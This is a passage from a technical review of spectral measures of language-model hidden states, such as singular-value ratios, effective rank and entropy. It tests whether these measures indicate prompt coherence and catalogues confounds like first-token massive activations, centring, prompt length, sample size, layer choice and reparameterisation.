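Ettori and colleagues do not centre the activations in the window, arguing that layer normalisation already makes them roughly mean-zero. However, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates rather than the mean across tokens, so a component shared by all tokens can still inflate the first eigenvalue.

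Their best detector for Llama 7B reached an AUROC of 0.89 with all the features and 0.79 with the best three. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. The researchers gave the model a passage with its matching question to obtain factual answers, and the passage with an unrelated question to obtain hallucinations. The detector may therefore be partly detecting that the question doesn't match the passage. If so, the result would be more relevant to prompt coherence than its label suggests, but it still would not show what the ratio contributes.

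*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), which builds on this detector, interprets highly correlated activations early in a response as a sign of coherent internal reasoning. The measurements in the original paper are less clear, because hallucinated responses had both larger sums of leading eigenvalues, which Ettori and colleagues describe as concentration, and higher entropy, which indicates spread. Both can be true if those responses have more energy overall, since the leading eigenvalues can then have a larger sum without making up a larger share of the total. The hallucinated responses also had a higher median eigenvalue, which suggests the same explanation.

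*Drift No More* (2026) uses the word "coherence" for a different spectral quantity. It scores one hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ against a reference matrix $\mathbf{K}$, which represents the current task, role and state of a system of several agents:

$$C(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{K}\mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2} = \sum_j \lambda_j\, p_j(\mathbf{h}),$$

where $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $\mathbf{K}$ and $p_j(\mathbf{h})$ is the share of the hidden state's squared length along the $j$-th eigenvector. If the reference has eigenvalues 4 and 1, a state along the first eigenvector scores 4, one along the second scores 1, and one halfway between them scores 2.5. This measures how well a state fits a chosen reference, so the same state can be coherent for one task and incoherent for another. The ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ has no external reference and describes only how a prompt's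 tokens relate to one another.

### A test on ten tokens

Ten unit-length token vectors are enough to test the proposed interpretation by hand. If eight lie along one direction and two along a perpendicular one, the squared singular values are 8 and 2, so the ratio is $\sqrt{8/2} = 2$. If five lie along each direction, the ratio is 1. Both results fit the interpretation, since the first prompt has a main theme and a digression, and the second has two equal themes.

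Suppose a prompt is one token repeated ten times and all ten hidden-state vectors are identical. The second singular value is then zero, so the ratio is infinite (strictly, undefined). If a higher ratio means a more coherent prompt, this meaningless text is as coherent as a prompt can be. The vectors can be identical in models such as Llama, where a token's position affects only the attention weights. Attention takes a weighted average over tokens, and an average of identical vectors is the same vector whatever the weights. Ten copies of one token with no start marker before them therefore have identical hidden states at every layer, apart from rounding errors.

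| Ten unit vectors | Ratio | Top share | Average cosine between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight and two, on perpendicular directions | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Five and five, on perpendicular directions | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Six together, four each on its own perpendicular direction | 2.45 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Ten identical | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Five one way, five the opposite way | infinite | 1 | −0.11 |

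The ratio can rise as the energy spreads out. The prompt with six tokens on its main theme and four unrelated digressions has a higher ratio, but a lower top share and average cosine, than the prompt with eight tokens on its theme.

The last row shows that the ratio ignores sign. Vectors that point in opposite directions lie on the same line, so they count as perfectly concentrated. If a model represented an instruction and its negation as opposite vectors, a prompt that contained both equally often would appear to have a single theme.

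These values are for uncentred vectors. Two distinct points always lie on one line, so after centring, both the eight-and-two prompt and the five-and-five prompt have one nonzero singular value and an infinite ratio. Interpreting the ratio in terms of one dominant theme therefore works only without centring, but an uncentred ratio also reflects anything the model adds to every token regardless of the text.

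### How concentration restates similarity

For rows of unit length, concentration is partly another way of describing how similar the tokens are to one another. The Gram matrix $\mathbf{H}\mathbf{H}^{\top}$ then contains the cosine of every pair of tokens, with ones on the diagonal, and its largest eigenvalue is $\sigma_1^2$. This eigenvalue is at least as large as $\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{H}\mathbf{H}^{\top}\mathbf{u}$ for any unit vector $\mathbf{u}$. If every entry of $\mathbf{u}$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, that expression is the sum of all the entries in the Gram matrix divided by $n$. Writing $\bar{c}$ for the average cosine between different tokens, the sum is $n + n(n-1)\bar{c}$. The total energy is $n$, so the top share satisfies

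$$p_1 \;\ge\; \frac{1 + (n-1)\bar{c}}{n} \;=\; \bar{c} + \frac{1-\bar{c}}{n} \;\ge\; \bar{c}.$$

An average cosine of 0.7 thus guarantees that the first direction holds at least 70% of the energy. But a high top share does not guarantee a high average cosine. The opposite vectors in the table have a top share of 1 and a slightly negative average cosine. If a high top share is found to predict some behaviour, researchers should check whether the average cosine, which needs no singular value decomposition, predicts it equally well.

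The ratio depends on similarity too, but also on the length of the prompt. Suppose every pair of tokens has a cosine of 0.5. The first squared singular value is then $(n+1)/2$ and each of the others is 1/2, so

$$\rho = \sqrt{n+1}.$$

When the prompt grows from 10 tokens to 1,000, the ratio rises from 3.3 to 31.6, which suggests much greater concentration. But effective rank on squared values also rises, from 5.3 to 63, which suggests much greater spread, and the top share only falls from 0.55 to 0.50. Real prompts are less uniform than this, and the ratio doesn't always grow with length. For example, a text that splits its tokens four to one between two perpendicular directions has a ratio of 2 at any length. But if part of the energy is scattered over many weak directions, a longer prompt can have a higher ratio without being more coherent.

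### Topic, fluency and logic

A prompt can be coherent in at least three senses. Its parts may share a topic. Its text may be fluent, with the words and sentences in a sensible order. Its instructions may be logically compatible, so a model can follow all of them at once. "Always answer in French" and "Never answer in French" share a topic but contradict each other. "Answer in French" and "Round all prices to the nearest euro" are compatible but have different topics. Shuffling the words of an instruction keeps its vocabulary, and hence much of its topic, but makes it unreadable.

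Given the cosine bound, the ratio is most likely to reflect shared topic, if tokens on the same subject have similar hidden states. Even then, a high value is not always desirable, because a well-written prompt may need several themes, such as a task, a table of data and instructions for formatting the answer.

The evidence on fluency comes from experiments that damage ordinary text. Skean and colleagues added repetition to Wikipedia passages by replacing each token, with a set probability, with a token from the same passage. In their examples the replacement is always the same word, so at a probability of 0.5 the passage becomes a few original words among many copies of "Mint". They then measured the matrix entropy of the passages' tokens in every layer of Pythia 410M, a small language model. As repetition increased, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. A spectral measure would therefore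 rate the damaged passages as more concentrated than the originals.

To create noise, they replaced tokens with random ones from the model's whole vocabulary. This raised entropy markedly in the first few layers and changed the deeper layers less. Ordinary text thus falls between repetitive text, which is more concentrated, and random text, which is less so. If the ratio behaves like entropy here, a high value cannot in general mean a more coherent prompt. A middle range of values might indicate coherence, but the choice of layer would matter, because repetition shows most clearly in the middle layers and random tokens in the early ones.

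Entropy also rose with prompt length, though more slowly after normalisation for length. This agrees with the calculation for equal cosines, in which effective rank grows with length even though the similarity between tokens stays the same.

A prompt's spectrum reflects the model and its training as well as the text, so a threshold for a coherent prompt would not carry over easily from one model to another. On ordinary text, Skean and colleagues found a deep dip in entropy in Pythia's middle layers, and the dip was deeper in larger Pythia models. Entropy in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, stayed high throughout. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had additional mathematical training and fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning, kept higher entropy than Qwen 2.5.

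Shuffling changes only the order of the words, while random replacement changes the vocabulary too. Reordering the rows of a matrix does not change its singular values, so in models that do not add position information to the starting vectors, shuffling a prompt has no effect on the spectrum before the first layer. Any later effect has to come from attention, which gives each token a different context after the shuffle.

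For their shuffling experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension with GRIDE, which generalises the TwoNN method by comparing distances to more remote neighbours, here the second and fourth. They cut a text of 1,024 tokens into blocks and shuffled them. The mildest level used four blocks of 256 tokens, and each further level used blocks a quarter the size of the previous ones, down to single tokens. They measured the damage to the text with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share, and BERTScore, which compares token vectors from another language model.

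| Block size | BLEU with original | BERTScore with original |
|---|---|---|
| Unshuffled | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 tokens | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 16 tokens | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 tokens | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 1 token | 0.03 | 0.76 |

Intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers in all cases. For one scientific text examined at every level of shuffling, the peak rose as the blocks became smaller, in line with the average rise for fully shuffled texts. Two other estimators gave similar results. Shuffling does not change the vocabulary, so the hidden states must depend on word order. But intrinsic dimension is not a spectral measure, so the result does not show that shuffling would lower $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$.

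It is also unclear whether intrinsic dimension measures coherence. Viswanathan and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with average surprisal, the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token that came next, and that this correlation already appears in the early layers. They explain the correlation by the model's final step, in which the last hidden states determine the token scores, and more varied scores go with less certain predictions. A high intrinsic dimension could therefore indicate either shuffled text or coherent text on an unfamiliar subject, since both are hard to predict.

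A linear classifier trained on the layer-by-layer profile of intrinsic dimension distinguished malicious from benign prompts with 90–95% accuracy, better than Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two widely used safety filters, on the same data. A classifier trained on the entropy of the model's intermediate predictions did about as well. According to the paper, engineered prompts dominate many public collections of attacks, so such a classifier may respond to their unusual style as well as their intent. The intrinsic-dimension classifier also uses the whole profile across layers, which contains much more information than one number from one layer.

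Hidden states can also reflect the order of sentences. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) describes a method that adds a prompt about coherence to each text, reads the hidden state at one position, and compares the distribution of these states between collections of texts. The measure responded more strongly as the researchers shuffled more sentences, while a comparison of token counts detected almost no difference. The model's next-token predictions shifted towards the word "incoherent" but did not consistently express a clear judgement. The method compares the hidden states themselves rather than how concentrated they are, and it evaluates collections of texts rather than single prompts.

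The most relevant evidence on logical compatibility concerns short stories rather than instructions. *When Context Misleads* (2026) examines coherence illusions, which are texts that do not make sense but seem to because part of the context fits. The stimuli include Dutch texts with the word for "again", which must refer back to something earlier. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2 model, the final-layer hidden states at that word hardly differed between coherent and incoherent versions of the same story, but differed more between stories. At the critical word, later in the text, the hidden states for the illusory version were closer to those for the coherent version than to those for an incoherent one.

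The model retained some of the distinction. The researchers trained linear classifiers to recognise the four versions from the hidden states, and concluded that the model keeps track of the discourse quite well; most errors involved confusion with the illusory version. Logical fit therefore seems to produce small differences in the hidden states that a trained classifier can find, while the subject of the story produces larger ones. The ratio of the two largest singular values would probably miss the effect of logical fit. Contradictory instructions could behave differently from stories, but testing this would require pairs of prompts with nearly the same words, one with compatible instructions and the other with contradictory ones.

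### The ratio for differences between prompts

The ratio is easier to interpret when the matrix contains differences between paired prompts. Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Principal Paths*, take pairs of texts that differ only in the words that express a concept, such as honest and dishonest. For each pair they subtract one last-token hidden state from the other, which largely removes what the two texts have in common, and stack the differences as rows. If the concept changes the hidden state in the same way in every context, the rows point in similar directions and $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ is large.

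Suppose four pairs have differences of (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first coordinate is the effect of the concept and the second varies with the context. The singular values are 6 and 2, so their ratio is 3. Reversing the signs of two of the differences would leave the ratio at 3, although the concept would then have opposite effects in different contexts. A high ratio therefore shows that the differences lie mostly along one axis, but one has to check the signs separately to know whether they point the same way along it.

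Tian and colleagues use the ratio to explain why such an axis stays stable from one layer to the next. They bound the angle $\theta$ between the leading directions in layers $l$ and $l+1$:

$$\sin\theta \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_1^{(l)}\left(\delta + \sqrt{\eta} + \sqrt{\zeta}\right)}{\sigma_1^{(l+1)} - \sigma_2^{(l+1)}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the rotation that the average context produces, $\eta$ measures how far individual contexts push the differences in a common direction, and $\zeta$ covers the error from treating the layer as linear. The denominator is the gap between the top two singular values. If the gap is small, a slight disturbance can make the second direction overtake the first.

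The theorem assumes that $\sigma_1$ is much larger than $\sigma_2$, but the measured ratios are modest. With varied contexts, their averages across layers ranged from 1.59 to 1.83 in four models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. The ratios exceeded those of a randomly shuffled baseline, especially in the first few layers. If the singular values change little between layers, a ratio of 1.83 multiplies the disturbance in the bound by 1.83/0.83, or about 2.2. The bound then limits the angle only if the three bracketed terms sum to less than about 0.45. The leading directions were still fairly stable, with an average absolute cosine of 0.79 to 0.88 between neighbouring layers.

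When the researchers put the same long passage in front of every text, the average ratio fell to between 1.29 and 1.36, and the cosine between layers fell by 0.06 to 0.09. If the ratio measured how uniform the text is, it should have risen, because the shared passage made the contexts more alike. Their explanation is that varied contexts disturb the differences in many directions that mostly cancel, whereas a shared passage disturbs them all in similar directions, which then compete with the concept. They acknowledge that the passage also made the prompts longer and changed their content, either of which could explain part of the drop.

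## What distorts a spectral measurement

Several factors can change a spectrum while the property of interest stays the same, including prompt length, the first token's hidden state, the average shared by all tokens, the number of samples, the layer and the definition of distance. Some of these effects are large enough to determine a result by themselves.

### Massive activations at the first token

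Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. The first token's hidden state has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 1. The first token's hidden state alone puts an energy of 1,000,000 in one direction, so $\sigma_1$ is at least 1,000. All the other directions together have an energy of at most 99, so $\sigma_2$ is at most $\sqrt{99}$. The top-singular-value ratio is therefore at least 100, whichever directions the other 99 hidden states point in.

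The rest of the prompt affects the ratio mainly through $\sigma_2$, and the ratio rises as the other states spread out, which is the wrong direction for a measure of concentration. If the other 99 states are perpendicular to the first token's state and all point the same way, the ratio is 100.5. If they are instead perpendicular to one another as well as to the first token's state, $\sigma_2$ is 1 and the ratio is 1,000. A prompt whose tokens have nothing in common therefore gets a ratio about ten times as high as a prompt with a single theme.

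Centring barely helps, because the long row shifts the average by only a hundredth of its own length. Subtracting the average therefore removes 1% of the energy in the long row's direction.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran six models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems. In the early layers, the length of the start marker's hidden state jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. At the same point, matrix entropy fell and the marker became an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention although it carries little meaning. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of this hidden state and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9.

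Their theorem generalises the example. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first row, $R$ the total energy of the other rows, $\alpha$ the fraction of $R$ that lies along the first row's direction, and $c = M/R$. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}.$$

The proof projects every row onto the direction of the first row. The energy along that direction is $M + \alpha R$, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest energy along any direction, so $\sigma_1^2$ is at least $M + \alpha R$. In the example, $c$ is about 10,100, so the top share is at least 0.9999 even if $\alpha$ is zero. A related bound on entropy puts the effective rank, computed from squared singular values, below 1.002. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the bounds almost coincided with the measured values, so the other tokens hardly affected these measures.

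An intervention in Llama 3 8B supports the causal claim. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward step adds to the start marker. The marker's hidden state then stayed within twice the length of the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They give these values in bits but label the plots as normalised entropy, so the corresponding effective rank is unclear. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and entropy recovered fully only when the researchers removed all of them.

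Much of the dip in middle-layer entropy that Skean and colleagues found in Pythia could come from one token. The compression appears at the same layer for every prompt, with similar results for code, prose and mathematics, so finding it tells us little about a particular prompt, though Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues believe it is useful to the model.

The direction of the long row is nearly constant too. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, once the massive activation had emerged, that token's hidden state pointed in nearly the same direction across tasks, inputs and all later layers. If such a row dominates the matrix, any two questions will have almost the same leading direction, whether they are rewordings of each other or unrelated.

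### When dropping the first token is not enough

Leaving out the first position fixes this in some models but not in others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, pooled tokens from many Wikipedia articles and centred them. In the middle layers of ten models, the first direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Excluding the first position cut that share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen2.5 7B. Some models also have further attention sinks, which *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes as fundamentally different from the one at the start marker.

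It is therefore safer to compare the length of every row with the lengths of the other rows in the same layer. An absolute threshold would not work for Gemma 7B, for example. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that its hidden states all start out long, and that the model creates the disparity by shortening the other tokens' states.

Another option is to remove the dominant direction from every row and analyse what remains. The dominant direction can hide much of what happens in the other directions. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, which reconstruct each hidden state from a few learned directions. The autoencoders reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first direction. Likewise, the top share and the participation ratio barely depend on how the remaining energy is distributed. In a model without massive activations,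 however, removing the first direction may remove the main theme of the text, so one should first check that a few very long rows cause that direction.

Attention sinks can also be associated with changes in the spectrum that no single extreme value explains. Yang and Song (*Before Attention Sinks Form*, 2026) studied 50 prompts of 64 tokens in each of four models. They counted a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the attention heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention, averaged over later tokens. They compared pairs of prompts in the same model and at the same layer, before either had formed a sink, using five spectral measures computed on centred matrices: entropy, effective rank, the top share, the share of the top five directions and the slope of the spectrum.

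These measures helped predict how soon a sink would form. When Yang and Song added them to measures of current attention, the average precision for predicting a sink in the next layer rose from 0.857 to 0.913. Average precision is high when the prompts about to form a sink rank above the others. In a stricter test that ranked prompts only against others in the same model and layer, the gain was 0.107 for sinks within two layers and 0.053 within three, with no clear gain within four.

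Results from Qwen3 8B show that one extreme activation can't be the whole explanation. Sinks formed at block 3 for 10 prompts and at block 7 for the other 40, but the abrupt jump in activation, where the largest value reached 10,000 times the median, came at block 6 in both groups. The spectral measures also remained informative after Yang and Song controlled for a few simple measures of the largest activations, but they added almost nothing beyond a broader set of 18 activation statistics. The spectrum therefore seems to summarise a change spread across the model's activations.

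The size of the effect is uncertain. On 372 further Qwen3 prompts, the gain for predicting a sink exactly two layers ahead was 0.102, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.223. With 256 tokens per prompt, 499 of 500 Qwen3 prompts formed their sink at the same block, which left almost no variation to predict. If the effect is real, two prompts can differ in effective rank at an early layer merely because one is closer to forming a sink, and a researcher could mistake that for a difference in coherence.

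### The shared mean

Centring matters most when hidden states share a large component. Suppose each of 100 hidden states is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, with the individual vectors perpendicular to the common one and to one another. Without centring, one squared singular value is 901 and the other 99 are 1. The ratio of the largest singular value to the next is then 30, and the effective rank computed from the squared values is 2.2. After centring, 99 equal singular values remain, so the ratio is 1 and the effective rank is 99.

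Papers that report effective rank differ in how they treat centring, even when they cite the same formula. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) centres the activations before applying Roy and Vetterli's definition, whereas *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) decomposes each batch's activation matrix and does not mention centring.

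*Meaning Contracts* (2026) reports that hidden states in a band of layers have an order that reflects meaning, but that this order becomes visible only after removing the dominant, high-variance directions. Centring alone does not remove them.

Centring can also remove what one wants to measure. If the rows are hidden states from several rewordings of one question, their common component may represent the meaning they share. Subtracting the average over a large collection of unrelated texts is a compromise, because it removes what the model adds to every text but keeps what is specific to this question. In either case, very long rows have to be removed before averaging because they can dominate the average. In the 100-token example, the single massive row gives the average a length of about 10, ten times that of an ordinary token's state.

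### Prompt length

A matrix of hidden states has one row per token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens, and each additional token can raise it. In *GRADE*, which presents a method for detecting gaps in a model's knowledge, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of input length in Llama 3.1 8B. They used HotpotQA questions that the model could not answer even with retrieved documents in the prompt. The rank of the hidden states had a correlation of 0.59 with input length, so length accounted for about 35% of the variation in rank. These hidden states are intermediate values in the feed-forward step, and the correlation may differ for the states that pass between layers.

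Wang and colleagues reduce the effect of length by taking the ratio of two ranks that both grow with it. They compute the gradient, which shows how the weights would have to change to lower the model's loss, and divide its stable rank by that of the hidden states. The gradient's stable rank had a correlation of 0.36 with length, and the ratio had a correlation of 0.18.

Dividing a rank by the number of tokens is simpler but can overcorrect. In the earlier example where every pair of tokens has a cosine of 0.5, effective rank per token falls from 0.53 for 10 tokens to 0.063 for 1,000, which wrongly suggests that the longer prompt is much more concentrated.

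Prompt length also changes the influence of a massive activation. If the first token's state has 100 times the norm of every other token's, it has 10,000 times the energy. The top direction's share of total energy is then at least 0.99 with 99 other tokens, but about 0.5 with 9,999 other tokens spread evenly over the remaining directions. Concentration may therefore appear to fall in long prompts only because the first token makes up less of the total.

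Sampling the same number of tokens from every prompt gives each the same number of rows, but the prompts are still not fully comparable, because tokens late in a long prompt have more context before them. Only prompts of equal length avoid differences in both row count and available context.

### Too few samples

When each row is a prompt or a sampled answer, the number of rows is often far below the number of coordinates. Two hundred rows have at most 200 nonzero singular values, even if the hidden states would fill thousands of directions given enough data. For independent Gaussian rows, the participation ratio measured from $n$ samples is approximately

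$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_n} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{n},$$

where PR is the value for unlimited data. With ten samples, true values of 4 and 50 appear as about 3 and 8. With 200 samples, they appear as 3.9 and 40. A study that samples ten answers per question will thus underestimate differences between questions, especially among those with the most varied answers.

In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) offer a corrected estimator of the participation ratio. They applied it to brain recordings and a language model's activations, and report that its results did not depend on sample size.

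Noise can also push the estimate up. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each row is a token's hidden state averaged over several contexts. Some noise remains after averaging and spreads over all the coordinates, which makes the data look higher-dimensional than they are. The size of this noise varied by a factor of 700 across the random seeds compared. The paper's remedy is to split the contexts into two halves, average the states separately in each, and take the covariance between the halves instead of within one. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it tends to cancel.

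A small sample can make the leading directions look better established than they are. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, split 400 text fragments into two halves of 200 and computed the covariance of the loss gradients for each half in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. These gradients measure how the prediction error responds to small changes in a hidden state. The top 128 directions from each half captured about 99% of that half's energy but only 5–7% of the other half's. For Mistral 7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, 128 random directions would capture about 3%.

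This result concerns gradients, so the figures do not carry over to the covariance of hidden states, but the same test works for both. The two halves gave almost the same concentration, 99%, for almost entirely different sets of directions, so a stable concentration does not show that the directions are stable. Bell therefore treats the 99% as a property of the sample, noting that 200 samples with a completely flat spectrum would put 64% of their energy into the top 128 directions.

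The variety of the sample matters as well as its size. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026), which studies simpler networks than transformers, warns that the diversity of the evaluation batch can be mistaken for an effect of the network, making rank appear to collapse when it has not. In any model, fifty questions about cooking will probably have a lower effective rank than fifty on unrelated subjects.

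### Choice of layer

The same prompt can look concentrated or spread out depending on the layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe a typical model as having little compression in the first 20% of its layers, strong compression up to about 85%, and renewed spread after that. In the last phase, the other tokens' states grow, and the disparity between them and the start marker's state drops from more than 1,000 to less than 10. The boundaries vary between models, and in some the first phase is only one layer long, so a comparison of two models at layer 10, or even at the same relative depth, can mix different phases.

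The best layer also depends on what it is used for. Classifiers trained on hidden states did best at 25–75% of a model's depth, while next-token predictions read directly from a layer kept improving up to the last one. In *From Associations to Activations*, the best layer also varied with how a word's hidden state was extracted. Similarity between hidden states best matched the models' choices of related words in the early to middle layers when a prompt asked about the word's meaning, and in later layers when the word's hidden states were averaged over many natural contexts.

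Testing many layers makes chance findings likely. If a researcher tests 32 layers separately at the 5% level and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 81% when the tests are independent. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which lowers the chance, but it can still be well above 5%.

### Choice of distance

A spectrum depends on how length and angle are measured, because the singular values come from Euclidean inner products between rows. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* compares distances between prompts at different depths. Raw Euclidean distances generally grew from layer to layer for meaningful, unrelated and random-token prompts alike, mostly because all the hidden states became longer. Centred cosine distance, which subtracts the mean and then compares only angles, showed differences in topic.

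Multiplying every row by the same factor changes only EigenScore and other measures based on the determinant. Multiplying rows by different factors can change all the measures. Scaling each row to unit length prevents both effects, but discards any information in the lengths.

Another approach weights directions by their effect on the output. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) argues that a few outlier dimensions with no bearing on the model's predictions can dominate raw distances. It measures a difference $\mathbf{v}$ between hidden states by

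$$\|\mathbf{v}\|_G = \|\mathbf{W}_U \mathbf{v}\|,$$

the length of the resulting change in the token scores. The corresponding spectrum is that of $\mathbf{H}\mathbf{W}_U^{\top}$ instead of $\mathbf{H}$. Suppose the hidden states vary ten times as much along one direction as along another, but $\mathbf{W}_U$ maps the stronger direction to zero. The raw ratio is 10, while the weighted spectrum contains only the weaker direction. The weighting is most natural in the last layer. At earlier layers, it ignores everything that the remaining layers do to the hidden state before $\mathbf{W}_U$ applies.

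### Controls

A study that relates a spectral measure to behaviour can rule out most of these distortions with a few routine steps:

- Drop the first token, then check the remaining rows for any that are far longer than the median. Report the result with and without them.
- Centre the matrix after removing those rows, and report both centred and uncentred values. State whether the average comes from the same prompt or from other texts.
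- Compare prompts with the same number of tokens. Where that is impossible, draw equal numbers of tokens and include prompt length as a variable in the analysis.
- Shuffle the spectral values among prompts within each model and layer, and repeat the analysis many times. Yang and Song did this 1,000 times, and the best shuffled score was 0.893, against 0.916 for the real data. If length varies, shuffle only among prompts of similar length.
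- For claims about particular directions, use a matched-spectrum null: keep the singular values and replace the directions with random ones. An effect that survives depends on the spectrum alone, not on what those directions represent.
- Report several layers from different phases, or all of them. If the analysis needs a single layer, choose it on one set of prompts and test it on another.
- Recompute the measure on random halves of the data and at several sample sizes. Compare the leading directions as well as the values, and treat an effective dimensionality that keeps rising with the number of samples as a lower bound.

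## Whether the spectrum can determine the output

Even a perfectly measured spectrum does not determine what a model will write, because the output also depends on the weights that act on the hidden states. Different spectra can also lead to identical outputs.

### Identical outputs from different spectra

For the four hidden states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the squared coordinates along each axis sum to 2, so both singular values are √2 and their ratio is 1. If the next step multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 3, then adds the results, its outputs are 2, −2, 3 and −3.

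Stretching the first axis tenfold turns the first two states into (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and lowering the first weight from 2 to 0.2 keeps the outputs at 2, −2, 3 and −3. But the singular values become 14.1 and 1.4, so their ratio rises from 1 to 10. The top share rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and the effective rank on squared values drops from 2 to 1.06.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) gives the general form. If the next step multiplies a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ by a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$, then for any invertible matrix $\mathbf{D}$

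$$(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D}^{-1})(\mathbf{D}\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}.$$

The choice of $\mathbf{D}$ can give the nonzero singular values of a hidden-state matrix any sizes, but it cannot change their number, which is the matrix's ordinary rank.

The same problem arises when comparing prompts within one model. Suppose prompt A has singular values of 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and prompt B has 1 and 2. The ratio of the larger value to the smaller is 2 for both prompts. Doubling the first coordinate everywhere and halving the weights that act on it changes the ratio to 4 for A and 1 for B. Doing the same to the second coordinate instead gives 1 for A and 4 for B. All three versions of the model produce the same outputs, but the prompts are equally concentrated in the original, A is more concentrated after the first change, and B is more concentrated after the second.

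Outputs can also change while the spectrum of the hidden states stays the same. Rotating hidden states does not change their singular values, but in one demonstration in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), rotating those of a simple network without adjusting the next weights changed its outputs by up to 25.5.

The same paper describes a student network trained to match the geometry of a teacher network's hidden states, but not their orientation. It scored 0.79 on centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of hidden states differ only by a rotation, a shift and an overall scale. Yet the two networks' top predictions agreed only half the time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical, was 6.18. A second student, trained to match the teacher's outputs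 directly, reached 0.0007. Some of the gap may come from geometry that the first student failed to copy, since 0.79 is an imperfect match.

### What normalisation layers allow

Not every such stretch is possible in a real transformer, because most current models normalise the hidden state before each attention or feed-forward step. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

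Without its gains, RMSNorm leaves the state (1, 1) unchanged. If we stretch the first axis by a factor of ten, the state becomes (10, 1), and RMSNorm turns it into about (1.41, 0.14). To undo the change, the next weights would have to multiply the second coordinate by about 7. But RMSNorm turns (0, 1) into about (0, 1.41) with or without the stretch, so that state needs no correction, and no single set of weights can give the original result for both states.

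Rotations and reflections, by contrast, preserve a vector's length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before and the next weights can undo the change. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) shows that RMSNorm models allow any rotation or reflection once the neighbouring weights absorb the gains. Models with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, allow only some of them. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) works with a narrower set of changes, which only reorder coordinates and flip signs. All these changes preserve the inner products between hidden states, and therefore the singular values.

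This protection covers the hidden states that pass between layers, but not every activation inside a layer. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), RMSNorm allows any rotation because no element-wise function directly follows it. Where such a function does follow, generally only reordering is possible. A gated feed-forward step, as in Llama, also allows rescaling, because it multiplies two branches together and one of them is linear. Making a unit in the linear branch ten times as large and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the output the same but changes the spectrum of the internal activations. Measurements inside the feed-forward step, such as Wang and colleagues' stable ranks, are therefore more exposed to the argument.

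Stretching the hidden states themselves requires extra operations. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes a mild case, in which the scale of the hidden states varies with depth. In Qwen3.5-9B, doubling the scale from layer 20 onwards changed no token score by more than 0.000014, which is rounding error. The doubling adds a multiplication on the path between layers, so the modified network no longer has the standard architecture. Only measures based on the determinant, such as EigenScore, would change.

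One could likewise add a stretch after any layer and reverse it before the next. The result would be an unusual network with the same outputs and a different spectrum. This shows that outputs do not logically determine the spectrum, but it gives little evidence about how much the spectra of ordinary trained models vary.

### Why trained models may still show a link

Training makes some coordinates more likely than others. Models start from similar random weights, learn from similar text and use similar update rules, so their hidden states could end up with similar shapes even though other shapes would work equally well.

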